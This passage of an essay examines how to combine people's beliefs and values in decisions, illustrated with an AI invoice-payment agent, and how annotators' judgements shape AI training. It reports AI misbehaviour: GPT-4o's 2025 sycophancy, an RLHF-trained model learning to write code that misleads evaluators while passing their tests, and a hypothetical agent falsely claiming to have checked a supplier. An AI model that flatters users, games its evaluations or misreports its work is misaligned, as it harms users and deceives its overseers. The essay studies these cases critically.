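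All five want the agent to pay at once rather than ask first, so counting the informed users five or fifty times makes no difference. But if everyone knew that the chance was 1%, asking first would win by three votes to two. Weighting can't produce that result because the people with the most to lose are the misinformed ones.

Correction can produce it, but only with a figure for p. Each user switches to "ask first" when p passes 1/L_i, which is 0.25% for a loss of £400, 0.5% for £200 and 1.25% for £80. The majority therefore changes at 0.5%. If one fraud expert says 0.6% and another says 2%, the majority would choose "ask first" either way, even though the estimates differ more than threefold. If they say 0.4% and 0.6%, the majority would choose "ask first" only on the second estimate, even though the two are much closer. Two groups of forecasters differed eightfold on the chance of extinction,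 so the threshold for a decision about releasing a powerful AI model could easily fall between their estimates.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Economists usually accept the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. This principle implies that the agent should pay at once. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a unanimous preference doesn't settle what society should prefer when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He calls this *spurious unanimity*.

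His example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life, but they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. An international organisation will pay for the bridge once everyone agrees to it, and everyone does.

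Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't rely on this agreement. Anyone who decides on society's behalf needs a reason for the decision, and a preference alone isn't one, since it may only express a taste. So the organisation has to look at why people want the bridge, and their reasons contradict each other. The Pareto principle can't be used to choose between them. Unanimous support therefore can't justify building the bridge, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

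The five users disagree less sharply. They all think most invoices are genuine and want to keep their money. But three of them favour paying at once only because they are wrong about the risk by a factor of ten, so their agreement is a poor justification too.

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make poor people better off. The cynics want only to be rid of the traditions and the sentimentalists want only to help the poor, but each group accepts the other effect to get the one it wants. Mongin would disregard this agreement as well.

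That seems too strict. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that people commonly approve of trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong. Trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. If one user wants the agent to pay at once to save time and another wants it to avoid late fees, neither has made an error.

Under one test, a unanimous preference counts only if some shared belief could lead everyone to hold it. The five users' preference would pass, because they would all favour paying at once if the chance of a loss were 0.1%. The test excludes unanimous preferences that depend on people holding conflicting beliefs, but it can still allow one based on a false belief.

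### The impossibility result

Instead of counting preferences, a group could combine its members' beliefs into one estimate of the risk and their values into one measure of what is at stake. It would then choose whatever does best on average by those two. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, looked for a procedure of this kind that meets three conditions:

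1. The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values.
2. If all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
3. The group never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another one.

They proved that the only procedures that always meet these conditions adopt one person's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows where the conflict comes from with an example of two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing at −5, so fighting is worthwhile for him only if his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Each thinks his own chance is at least 85%, so both want to fight.

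If the two duellists' values get equal weight, the winner's 1 and the loser's −5 add up to −4, whoever wins. By these combined values, the duel is a bad idea at any odds. The group would therefore call it off even though both members want it, which breaks the third condition.

Mongin describes a closely related theorem about an observer who must follow the same rules of rational choice as the individuals and also accept their unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle). Given some technical assumptions, she can do both only by copying one individual's probabilities or one individual's values. With a slightly stronger version of the Pareto principle, she can't do both. Most writers respond by giving up the Pareto principle, because they think the observer's rationality matters more.

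### A repair, and what it leaves open

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also blame the Pareto principle, but they want to keep part of it. They worry that if nobody can combine everyone's preferences, a ruling party may feel excused from trying to represent all of society. Under their weaker condition, society has to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Strictly, the condition covers cases where everyone is indifferent between two such options. It would apply to a bet on a coin that everyone considers fair, but not to the duel or to paying at once in the five-person example.

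They proved that society's probabilities must then be a weighted combination of the individuals' probabilities, and its values a weighted combination of their values. The proof assumes that society and each individual assign probabilities to events and numerical values to outcomes, and choose the option with the highest expected value. It also assumes that people can divide any event into less likely ones, which guarantees that there are enough events whose probability everyone agrees on.

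The theorem allows the weights for beliefs to differ from the weights for values. This is useful because the person with the best evidence about fraud has no special claim to decide how much a loss matters. If all five users' beliefs count equally, the combined chance of a loss is 0.46%, just under the 0.5% threshold, and paying at once still wins. If we count the informed users' estimates twice but still count everyone's losses equally, the combined chance rises to about 0.61% and "ask first" wins, whether we take a majority vote or add up everyone's gains and losses.

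Averaging at all would be odd, though, when two of the five users know the answer. The three misinformed users would presumably prefer the true figure to a compromise between it and their own mistake. Averaging makes more sense when people have comparable evidence and still disagree.

An average can be badly wrong even when nobody has made a mistake. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in a hundred is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that together they drew an even number of white balls (none or two).

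If both have drawn white, each thinks the other almost certainly drew black, and so answers 1%. The average is also 1%. But an observer who understands the set-up can infer from these answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

The same could happen with the payment agent. A fraud analyst might know that criminals have begun to imitate a certain supplier's invoices, while an engineer knows that the agent doesn't check that supplier's bank details. Each thinks a loss is unlikely, but both would be alarmed if they told each other what they know. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses this kind of case to object to the repair, because the repair can commit society to a preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. Anyone who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the repair would also know enough to pool that information.

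Another repair, in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. This would presumably exclude 0.1% if the company's payment records showed 1%. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) allows society to keep a range of probabilities when people's beliefs conflict. For the five users, that range could run from 0.1% to 1%, which includes the 0.5% line, so the range alone would not determine the default.

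The type of average also affects the result. Dietrich (2021) argues in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group that wants to respond to new evidence as a rational individual would has to combine beliefs with a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For the five users, the geometric average is about 0.25%, roughly half the ordinary average.

### Should policy follow the risk people fear?

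So far we have assumed that a false belief about a risk should not affect the decision. *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992) tests this assumption with an imaginary case. The reader is in charge of environmental protection in Happyville, a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident believes may be causing cancer.

Ten of the world's best risk assessors, including several from a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, have tested the substance. They found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust officials and are still frightened. Each would pay $1,000 a year to have the substance removed. Portney asked whether removing it is worth $1 million a year, nothing, or something in between.

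The case for $1 million is that economists generally measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes the argument that governments shouldn't distort consumers' preferences in an economic analysis, just as they may not change an election result because they have a theory that voters are biased. An official with the power to set aside false beliefs might also set aside true ones she found inconvenient.

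The argument for spending nothing on a filter is that the residents want to avoid cancer, and a filter won't help them do that. The $1 million could instead pay for cancer screening or safer roads.

But fear is also a harm, and a filter might relieve it. In *Fear Assessment* (2004), the legal scholar Matthew Adler proposes that regulators count "fear-days" much as they count days of headaches or coughing. They would estimate how many fear-days a regulation prevents and use surveys to put a price on each. Suppose a filter would spare each resident 50 days of worry a year, and each day is valued at $4. The annual benefit would be $200 per resident, or $200,000 for the town. Adler doesn't want perceived risk to determine regulation, because fear is only one of many ways a hazard and its regulation affect people's welfare.

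The economist Olof Johansson-Stenman takes a similar position. In *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* (2003), he assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepts that this is sometimes paternalistic. But he thinks perceived risk still matters, because people suffer from worrying about it. *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (2008) also considers "fat taxes", which could discourage people from buying food whose risks they misjudge.

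*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares a populist director, who relies on the residents' beliefs about cancer, with a paternalistic one, who relies on her own. Salanié and Treich point out that the paternalist must allow for how people respond to regulation, so even she might decide to clean the water. For example, frightened residents might otherwise spend more on bottled water than the filter would cost.

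The right answer therefore seems to lie between zero and $1 million, as long as the fear persists. Portney assumes that it does in Happyville, but in a real town, a trusted local doctor might be able to calm people for much less than the price of a filter.

Portney then changes the story so that a company has contaminated the water and the residents are suing it. The evidence still shows no danger. Should the company pay $1 million a year in damages? It's harder to say yes when the money belongs to someone else. The company may owe the residents something for frightening them, but not for cancers that it isn't causing. Similarly, if people wrongly fear an AI system and want a ban, their fear is a reason to take some precautions, but a ban would also harm everyone who relies on the system.

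We can add worry to the payment formula. If worrying about the agent is as bad for a user as losing w_i pounds per invoice, paying at once is worth 1 − w_i − p × L_i to her. A company that knows the true p can use it in place of her guess, but it can't set her worry to zero just because it is exaggerated. An informed user with a loss of £80 would want the agent to ask first if her worry were as bad as losing more than 20p per invoice.

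Unlike the residents of Happyville, who are too frightened, the three misinformed users aren't frightened enough. A company that followed these users' perceptions would cost them money.

### Asking for the belief as well as the choice

To correct a user's belief without changing her values, a researcher needs to know both. If she chooses to pay at once, her choice shows only that p_i × L_i, the chance she gives a loss times the size she puts on it, is below 1. Suppose one user thinks the chance is 0.1% and puts the loss at £400, while another thinks the chance is 0.5% and puts the loss at £80. They make the same choice because the product is 0.4 for both. At the true rate of 1%, only the user with the £400 loss would switch to "ask first". The researcher therefore has to ask people how likely they think a loss is, as well as what they want.

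He could also use bets to infer what a user believes. If she would rather have a bet that pays £10 if the next invoice is fake than a ticket with a 0.2% chance of winning £10, she seems to think the chance of fraud is above 0.2%. But this assumes that £10 is worth the same to her whether or not someone has just defrauded her. Mongin's analysis excludes this complication, which theorists call state-dependent utility. Asking her for the probability is simpler, although many people find it hard to tell 0.1% from 1%.

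Values can also contain beliefs. When a user puts her loss at £200, she may be assuming that she would miss a rent payment and that her landlord would charge her for it. Mongin discusses economists who set aside people's probabilities but accept their valuations of outcomes. Critics object that no outcome is final, because each leads to further uncertain outcomes. Mongin finds this objection powerful.

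Separating beliefs from values can still be useful, but a researcher has to decide how far to pursue it. Checking what users believe about refunds and late fees would probably catch the most important errors.

### What counts as a loss?

The probability of a loss depends on what people count as a loss. Suppose that 1% of payments go to fraudsters, and the bank refunds 60% of those within a month. Someone who thinks a refunded payment does no harm would put the chance of a loss at 0.4%. Someone who hates a criminal having her money and details, even briefly, would put it at 1%.

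If p is 0.4%, most of the five users would want to pay at once, but if it is 1%, most would want the agent to ask first. The company can't tell from its payment records which figure to use.

Slovic found that laypeople's judgements of risk also depend on fairness. New Scientist's *No cause for alarm* (1996) describes research in which people cared whether the victims had been told about a risk and whether they would be compensated. A user might therefore mind losing £200 through an agent's unauthorised payment more than losing it through her own carelessness.

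### Attitudes to risk

People who agree about both the probability and the size of a loss can still choose differently, like the two diners who disagreed about whether to try for a table at the restaurant. The formula does not capture this because it includes only the average result. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone would find them equally attractive.

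A rough way to include attitude to risk is to multiply the expected loss by a number k_i, which is above 1 for a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

1 − k_i × p_i × L_i

At a 1% chance of a loss, the informed users would switch to "ask first" if k_i were above 1.25.

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that are hard to explain if a cautious person simply minds losses more, which would make k_i part of L_i. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices offer an 11% chance of $1 million in exchange for a 10% chance of $5 million, but people keep the $1 million chance in the first case and give it up in the second. If they cared only about the average value of the outcomes, no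 set of values for the money could explain both choices.

The theorems about combining beliefs and values also have this limitation, because they assume that people maximise an average. But allowing for other attitudes to risk doesn't remove the difficulty. Gilboa and colleagues mention later work that proved similar impossibility results for more general kinds of preference.

Clatterbuck and her co-authors distinguish between two reasons for caution, disliking unknown odds and wanting above all to avoid the worst outcome. Telling a user the fraud rate may reassure her if she dislikes unknown odds, but she may stay just as cautious if she wants to avoid the worst outcome. Other people ignore very unlikely outcomes, which could lead them to disregard a small chance of catastrophe. Nobody can supply reliable odds for the outcomes of releasing a powerful AI model, so a person who dislikes unknown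 odds has a lasting reason for caution.

Researchers who correct users' beliefs about a risk still have a good reason to let each user decide how cautious to be (k_i). They can check a belief about refunds against the bank's rules, but they have nothing comparable for checking k_i. Some theorists think that maximising the average is the only rational way to choose, but Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a view, now standard in welfare economics, that assessments of people's welfare should accept that people don't choose this way.

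An AI agent could then combine the true fraud rate with its user's own attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues call an agent that copies its user's attitude a *proxy agent*, and one whose attitude the developer fixes or limits to get good outcomes an *off-the-shelf tool*. A proxy makes sense when the agent can lose only the user's money. The case for limits is stronger when the agent can also lose her customers' money, because a reckless user is not entitled to gamble with their money.

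### Learning values from decisions

An agent might work out how much a user minds a loss by watching what she decides, instead of asking her. *Inverse decision theory* is a method of inferring from someone's decisions how bad she thinks different mistakes are. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of a doctor who has to decide which patients in an emergency room to treat for a heart attack. She can make the mistake of treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack, or of failing to treat one who is.

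If the doctor minimizes the expected harm from her mistakes, she will treat every patient whose chance of a heart attack is above some threshold. We can infer from the threshold how bad she considers a missed heart attack compared with unnecessary treatment. Suppose the threshold is 20%. For a patient at exactly that risk, treating and not treating must seem equally good to her. Treating is a mistake in 80% of such cases and not treating in 20%, so she must consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

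The method needs uncertain cases, because if every diagnosis were certain, a cautious doctor and a relaxed one would treat the same patients, and nobody could infer their values. Cases near the threshold for treatment are the most informative, and halving the margin of error takes about twice as many decisions.

A payment agent could apply this to invoices. A user with a loss of £200 should let the agent pay any invoice with less than a 0.5% chance of being fake, and check the rest herself. If the agent knew each invoice's true chance of being fake, it could see that she switches at 0.5% and infer a loss of 1/0.005, or £200. Her threshold would also reflect any extra weight she gives to bad outcomes. The agent couldn't tell how much of her caution comes from that weight (k_i) and how much from the loss (L_i), but it wouldn't need to know this to handle more invoices of the same kind.

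However, the method assumes that the person and the algorithm use the same probabilities. Suppose the user underestimates every chance tenfold, like the three misinformed users. An invoice with a 5% chance of being fake looks to her like one with a 0.5% chance, so she approves everything below 5%. The agent would infer from that threshold that she puts the loss at only £20. It would mistake her underestimate for tolerance of risk and pay invoices that she would want to check if she knew the odds.

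Laidlaw and Russell do allow for some imperfect decisions, such as those of a doctor who ignores part of each patient's records. If researchers know which decision rules she is choosing from, they can still recover how she compares the two mistakes, and under further conditions they can do so without knowing the rules. But in both cases Laidlaw and Russell assume that she picks the best of those rules given the true probabilities, which a user who is wrong about the fraud rate doesn't do.

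A developer could reduce this problem by having the agent show its estimate of the chance of fraud before the user decides about each invoice. Her decisions would then be much better evidence of her values, if the estimate is accurate and she reads and believes it.

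## What role do people's answers play in training AI?

A payment agent can learn from its user's decisions how much she minds a loss, but its developer has to set its default behaviour before it has any users. Developers do this partly by training models on the judgements of annotators, who may know little about invoice fraud. Whether their ignorance matters depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgements can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and argues that each needs different annotators, instructions and ways of checking and combining the answers.

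### Three roles for annotators

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Suppose a company has decided that its agent must always ask before paying a new supplier. Its annotators only have to spot outputs that break this rule, even if they think the rule is silly. The company should choose people who are likely to judge as its designers would, and it can test them against answers that the designers have already written. The designers can overrule an annotator who disagrees with them. Disagreement among the annotators is noise, so taking the majority answer usually corrects for it. Knowing a lot about fraud doesn't help an annotator unless the instructions call for that knowledge.

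When an annotator's answer serves as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds. If the question is about a fact, such as whether a model has recommended the right dose of a medicine, developers have good reason to prefer annotators who know more about it. They can also check whether annotators agree, because people who can judge the same fact accurately should tend to give the same answer. A majority vote may be suitable here because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 annotators each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

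If a developer wants to know what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a joke offensive, it can ask a representative group or a few people who are good at judging what others think. It shouldn't remove annotators for disagreeing, since their disagreement is part of what it wants to know. It should also keep the percentage who gave each answer, because if 30% of people find a joke offensive, a majority vote would record only "not offensive".

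In the authority role, annotators have a say because they represent the public, and Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". They are making a decision rather than reporting a fact, so the developer has no correct answers to test them against and no reason to expect them to agree. How to combine their answers is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, though a minority may need some protection. Knowing more about the risk doesn't give an annotator a stronger claim to a place in the group.

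Developers can signal which role they intend people's answers to play by how they word the question. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests that annotators are extending the company's policy, and "Given what you know, is this true?" suggests that their answers will be used as evidence. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all invites annotators to exercise authority over what the system can do.

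### Why some mixtures fail

Coyne thinks a developer can't treat people's answers as an independent authority while also using them to extend the designers' judgement. A group has no independent authority if the developer picks its members for agreeing with the designers, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they deviate.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the annotator has to both do what the designers want and report the facts. They don't conflict when the designers only want to get the facts right. In that case, the designers should choose annotators who know the subject.

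Evidence and authority are easier to combine. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example of juries, whose verdicts we accept partly because they tend to be accurate and partly because the jurors were chosen at random. But an annotator may find it hard to look for the truth and represent other people at the same time.

Vague instructions can accidentally mix the roles. In 2022 OpenAI told the annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator couldn't tell whether to judge "harmless" by company policy, the community's view or her own. With the payment agent, one annotator might choose "pay at once" because she thinks the company wants speed, and another because he would accept an occasional loss himself. The reward model would learn from both choices as if they meant the same thing.

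Coyne also worries about developers who say they are deferring to experts or the public but keep control of the result. If the model then harms someone, the developer can appear to share the blame with its annotators, even though the developer made the decision.

He advises splitting judgements by kind and collecting each kind separately. The designers can choose the model's tone, since it is their product. People who know medicine should judge doses, and a community sample should judge offensiveness. For questions such as whether a model should take sides in a political controversy, he recommends a representative group with authority. This takes more computing power than a single process, and the developer still has to decide how much each set of answers counts when they conflict. Coyne replies that developers already make that decision whenever they train a model on a single score, usually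 without saying so.

### Splitting the payment agent's question

Coyne's advice fits payment agents well, though he doesn't discuss them. "Should the agent pay at once?" contains at least three questions, and different people are well placed to answer them.

| Question | Role of the answers | Who should answer | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent pay a fake invoice? | Evidence about a fact | Fraud analysts and engineers, using payment records | Pool the evidence into one estimate |
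| How bad is such a payment? | Evidence about people's lives and preferences | Victims and a representative sample of users | Keep the range of answers |
| How often is it acceptable, if other people may lose money too? | Authority | A representative group of the people affected | Use a fair voting rule |

Suppose a representative group decides that an agent with access to other people's money may pay invoices without asking only if it pays at most one fake invoice in 200. If its rate, estimated from its records, is one in 100, it has to ask first. If engineers later reduce the rate to one in 250, it can pay without asking, and no new vote is needed. The fraud analyst's knowledge affects the result through the estimate, but he gets no extra vote on the limit.

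The questions aren't completely independent, because people can't set a sensible limit without some idea of how a loss affects its victims. The group would therefore need to hear from victims before voting.

### Whom developers have chosen

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it used annotators to extend its researchers' own judgement. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and said that they were training the model on their own preferences. They counted agreement with them below 75% as a reason to reject an annotator. They could therefore reject someone who disagreed because she knew about a risk they had missed.

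Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach in 2022. They let crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They didn't filter these workers by agreement, and chose them mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. Coyne sees this as the evidence role, with the researchers relying on the wisdom of the crowd. But someone can have a sophisticated conversation about household chemicals without knowing which ones are dangerous to mix.

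*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset came from only 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Each prompt had a single annotator, so nobody could see whether others would have disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built a newer dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, or about 65 each. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much they disagreed. Annotators chose the answer they preferred out of four. This works for studying preferences, but it gives annotators no reason to look up facts they are unsure about. The quality checks, which included attention tests and audits of written explanations, are better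 at catching careless annotators than mistaken ones.

The preferences annotators can express also depend on the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues studied whether AI answers reflected what sociologists call survival values, which put economic and physical security ahead of personal autonomy. When a model produced four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 30% of the sets on average contained at least one such answer. Telling a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised the figure to 53%. Similarly, if a payment agent pays immediately in all four answers, an annotator who knows how common fraud is still can't choose an answer in which the agent asks first.

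### Asking for reasons as well as rankings

A developer can learn more about why people prefer an output by asking them to write or rate criteria for a good one. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI built this way from the answers of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible replies to a prompt. They then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own. If a user asked for help forging adoption papers, for example, participants wanted the model to explain the legal risks and recommend a lawyer.

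A reply earns points for each criterion it meets. In the full version of the dataset, the number of points is the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that only its author saw and rated 10 is also worth 10 × 1 = 10 points. One person with a strong view can therefore have as much effect as 16 people with a moderate one, whether that person knows about a danger the others overlooked or firmly believes something false.

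Hitzig and colleagues removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, but not those based on false beliefs. Still, anyone can read the remaining criteria and look for mistakes, which is impossible with a ranking alone. When they tested the scores on new replies, people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to bring out people's reasons. Before annotators write a rule for how an AI should respond to a risky request, software shows them the choices behind different possible answers, such as what to assume about the person asking. Participants said that it helped them see these choices, but there were only 15 of them, across three fields.

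OpenAI also used the same 1,000 people's answers to revise its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers turned participants' disagreements with the document into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopted some and postponed or set aside others. Participants had ranked replies to individual prompts, so their answers didn't necessarily account for wider dangers, such as a permissive rule enabling mass manipulation. OpenAI said it would need more deliberation and expert input before making bigger changes.

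In Coyne's terms, the public provided evidence and OpenAI kept the authority. That seems reasonable, since participants weren't asked to consider the larger risks. But it means the revised document is OpenAI's decision, and consulting the public doesn't let the company share responsibility for it.

### When users liked a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Replies like these could feel supportive to someone in a crisis and still harm them.

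OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model. These ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

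This case doesn't clearly show that the testers' opinions should have counted for more than the users'. The testers hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. They were also experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and it discourages flattery. They were therefore partly in the extension role, judging the model by the company's standards as well as by any special knowledge of what flattery does to people.

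The users' ratings were decent evidence that people enjoyed the replies. They were much weaker evidence that the replies were good for people, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to a reply encouraging her to act impulsively doesn't yet know how her decision will turn out. OpenAI's mistake was to rely on evidence that users enjoyed the replies when deciding whether the replies were harmful.

The company promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release even when users' ratings were good, rather than give more weight to testers' opinions. Safety tests could already block a release, but they mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. The company also had its own staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in its most advanced models.

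A veto of this kind is also risky, because testers might block something that users like for good reasons. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that no single default can suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. The veto is easiest to justify when testers can point to a likely harm. If they only dislike a chatty tone, they know no more than users do about what users enjoy.

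### When training exploits what annotators don't know

An annotator's ignorance can also affect what a model learns to do. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how accurately people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained on human feedback, checking their judgments against known correct answers. On programming tasks, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. The model learned this through ordinary training methods, although nobody had set out to make it deceptive.

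Something similar could happen with the payment agent. Suppose annotators rate payments higher when the agent adds the note "I have checked this supplier", but they can't see whether it actually checked. Training would then encourage the agent to write the note whether or not it had checked.

Hiring more annotators wouldn't help much, because the same note would mislead most of them. Condorcet's theorem applies only if their errors are independent. Even a fraud expert might miss the problem if he saw only the note. The developer would do better to show annotators a record of what the agent did.

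The flattery in GPT-4o is a later example of training that rewarded what people liked over what was good for them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites studies from 2024 that found more ordinary biases in how people judge AI answers. People thought confident answers were more factual than they were, and preferred answers that agreed with them.

### Do people reward what they say matters?

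A developer might hope to avoid these problems by asking people for their priorities directly. Chen and colleagues tested how well such priorities match people's ratings of AI answers, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated from 0 to 100 how important it is that an AI's answers are safe, factual, helpful and so on. They then held several conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

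On average, participants rated the importance of safety at about 80. Yet phrases that urged caution barely affected their ratings of answers, and refusals and disclaimers lowered them. Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in the same conversation scored about 5.6 points higher, when other measured features were equal.

This doesn't prove that people cared less about safety than they claimed, because counting cautious phrases was a poor way to measure safety. The count had almost no connection with how safe participants thought an answer was, and most of the other text measures had the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues used such measures, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't reward it detectably more. But when they used other participants' impressions of each model, they found a clear link between giving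 a quality higher priority and giving better ratings to models that others saw as strong on it.

The researchers interpret this result cautiously because the impressions covered only the answers that participants had preferred, and models that scored well on one quality usually scored well on all seven. The participants were also crowdworkers, and the models they judged are now old.

The result still helps in deciding where knowledge matters. A person who rewards the answer that seems safest to her expresses a value (that safety matters) and a belief (that this answer is safe). Other people's impressions can't show whether the belief is true, since they may all be making the same mistake. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual, but the density of names and numbers hardly affected how factual an answer seemed. A developer could therefore take the priorities from a representative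 sample and ask people who know the subject to judge which answers are actually safe or factual.

Developers may also learn more from specific questions than from general ones. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their ratings, but their ranking of the seven general qualities didn't predict this. For example, the developer of a payment agent may learn more by asking "Should it check with you before paying a new supplier?" than by asking how much safety matters.

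Working out one person's values from her ratings alone would be much harder. A model trained on everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time when predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. Adding her stated priorities didn't detectably improve its accuracy, and the most useful personal information, her written feedback on other conversations, added only 0.13 percentage points. Most participants had only about six conversations, so a longer history might help.

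People who use the same word for a priority may want different things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written answers from the PRISM survey and found that 49% of people asked for truthfulness. Some of them meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the model to give unpopular views. People also disagreed about guardrails, the limits that stop a model from answering certain requests. A toxicologist can estimate how many poisonings a guardrail on questions about household chemicals would prevent, but that estimate doesn't determine how many harmless questions the model should refuse to prevent one poisoning.

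## Does weighting people by knowledge give better results?

A toxicologist's estimate of how many people a chatbot's answer would poison should count for more than a layperson's guess. For simple questions of fact, two economists have derived a formula for how much more. The formula's conditions show when weighting by knowledge works.

### The best weights when there is a right answer

Suppose several people look at an invoice and each says whether it is fake. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed how to combine their votes so that the group is right as often as possible. If a person gives the right answer with probability q, her vote should have a weight of

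ln(q / (1 − q)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The group then chooses the answer with the greater total weight.

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The more accurate person outvotes five of the less accurate people, whose weights total 2.03, but loses to six, whose weights total 2.43. Someone who is right half the time gets zero, because their answers are no better than a coin toss. Someone who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, because their answer of "fake" is weak evidence that the invoice is genuine.

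The weights measure how strong each person's evidence is. The better judge is nine times as likely to say "fake" about a fake invoice as about a genuine one. When one of the weaker judges says "genuine", this favours that answer by only 1.5 to 1. Five of them together favour it by 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is less than nine, but a sixth raises this to 11.4 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

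Weighting people by knowledge can make a group much more accurate. If one judge is right 90% of the time and four are right 60% of the time, a simple majority vote is right about 79% of the time. The best weighting follows only the most accurate judge, which raises this to 90%.

As with Condorcet's jury theorem, weighting people by knowledge works only if their mistakes are independent. If five judges all learned to spot fakes from the same out-of-date article, their five votes will provide little more information than one vote.

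Weighting people also requires knowing how accurate each person is, and a short test measures that poorly. If 100 people who are each right 60% of the time answer ten test questions, about five of them will get nine or ten right by luck. The formula would give those with nine right the same weight as a real expert, and those with ten right an infinite weight.

The formula's simple form assumes that fake and genuine invoices are equally common and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Adding a fixed number to one side's total corrects for both assumptions. But the judges' accuracy doesn't determine how much worse it is to pay a fake invoice than to delay a genuine one, which is a question of values.

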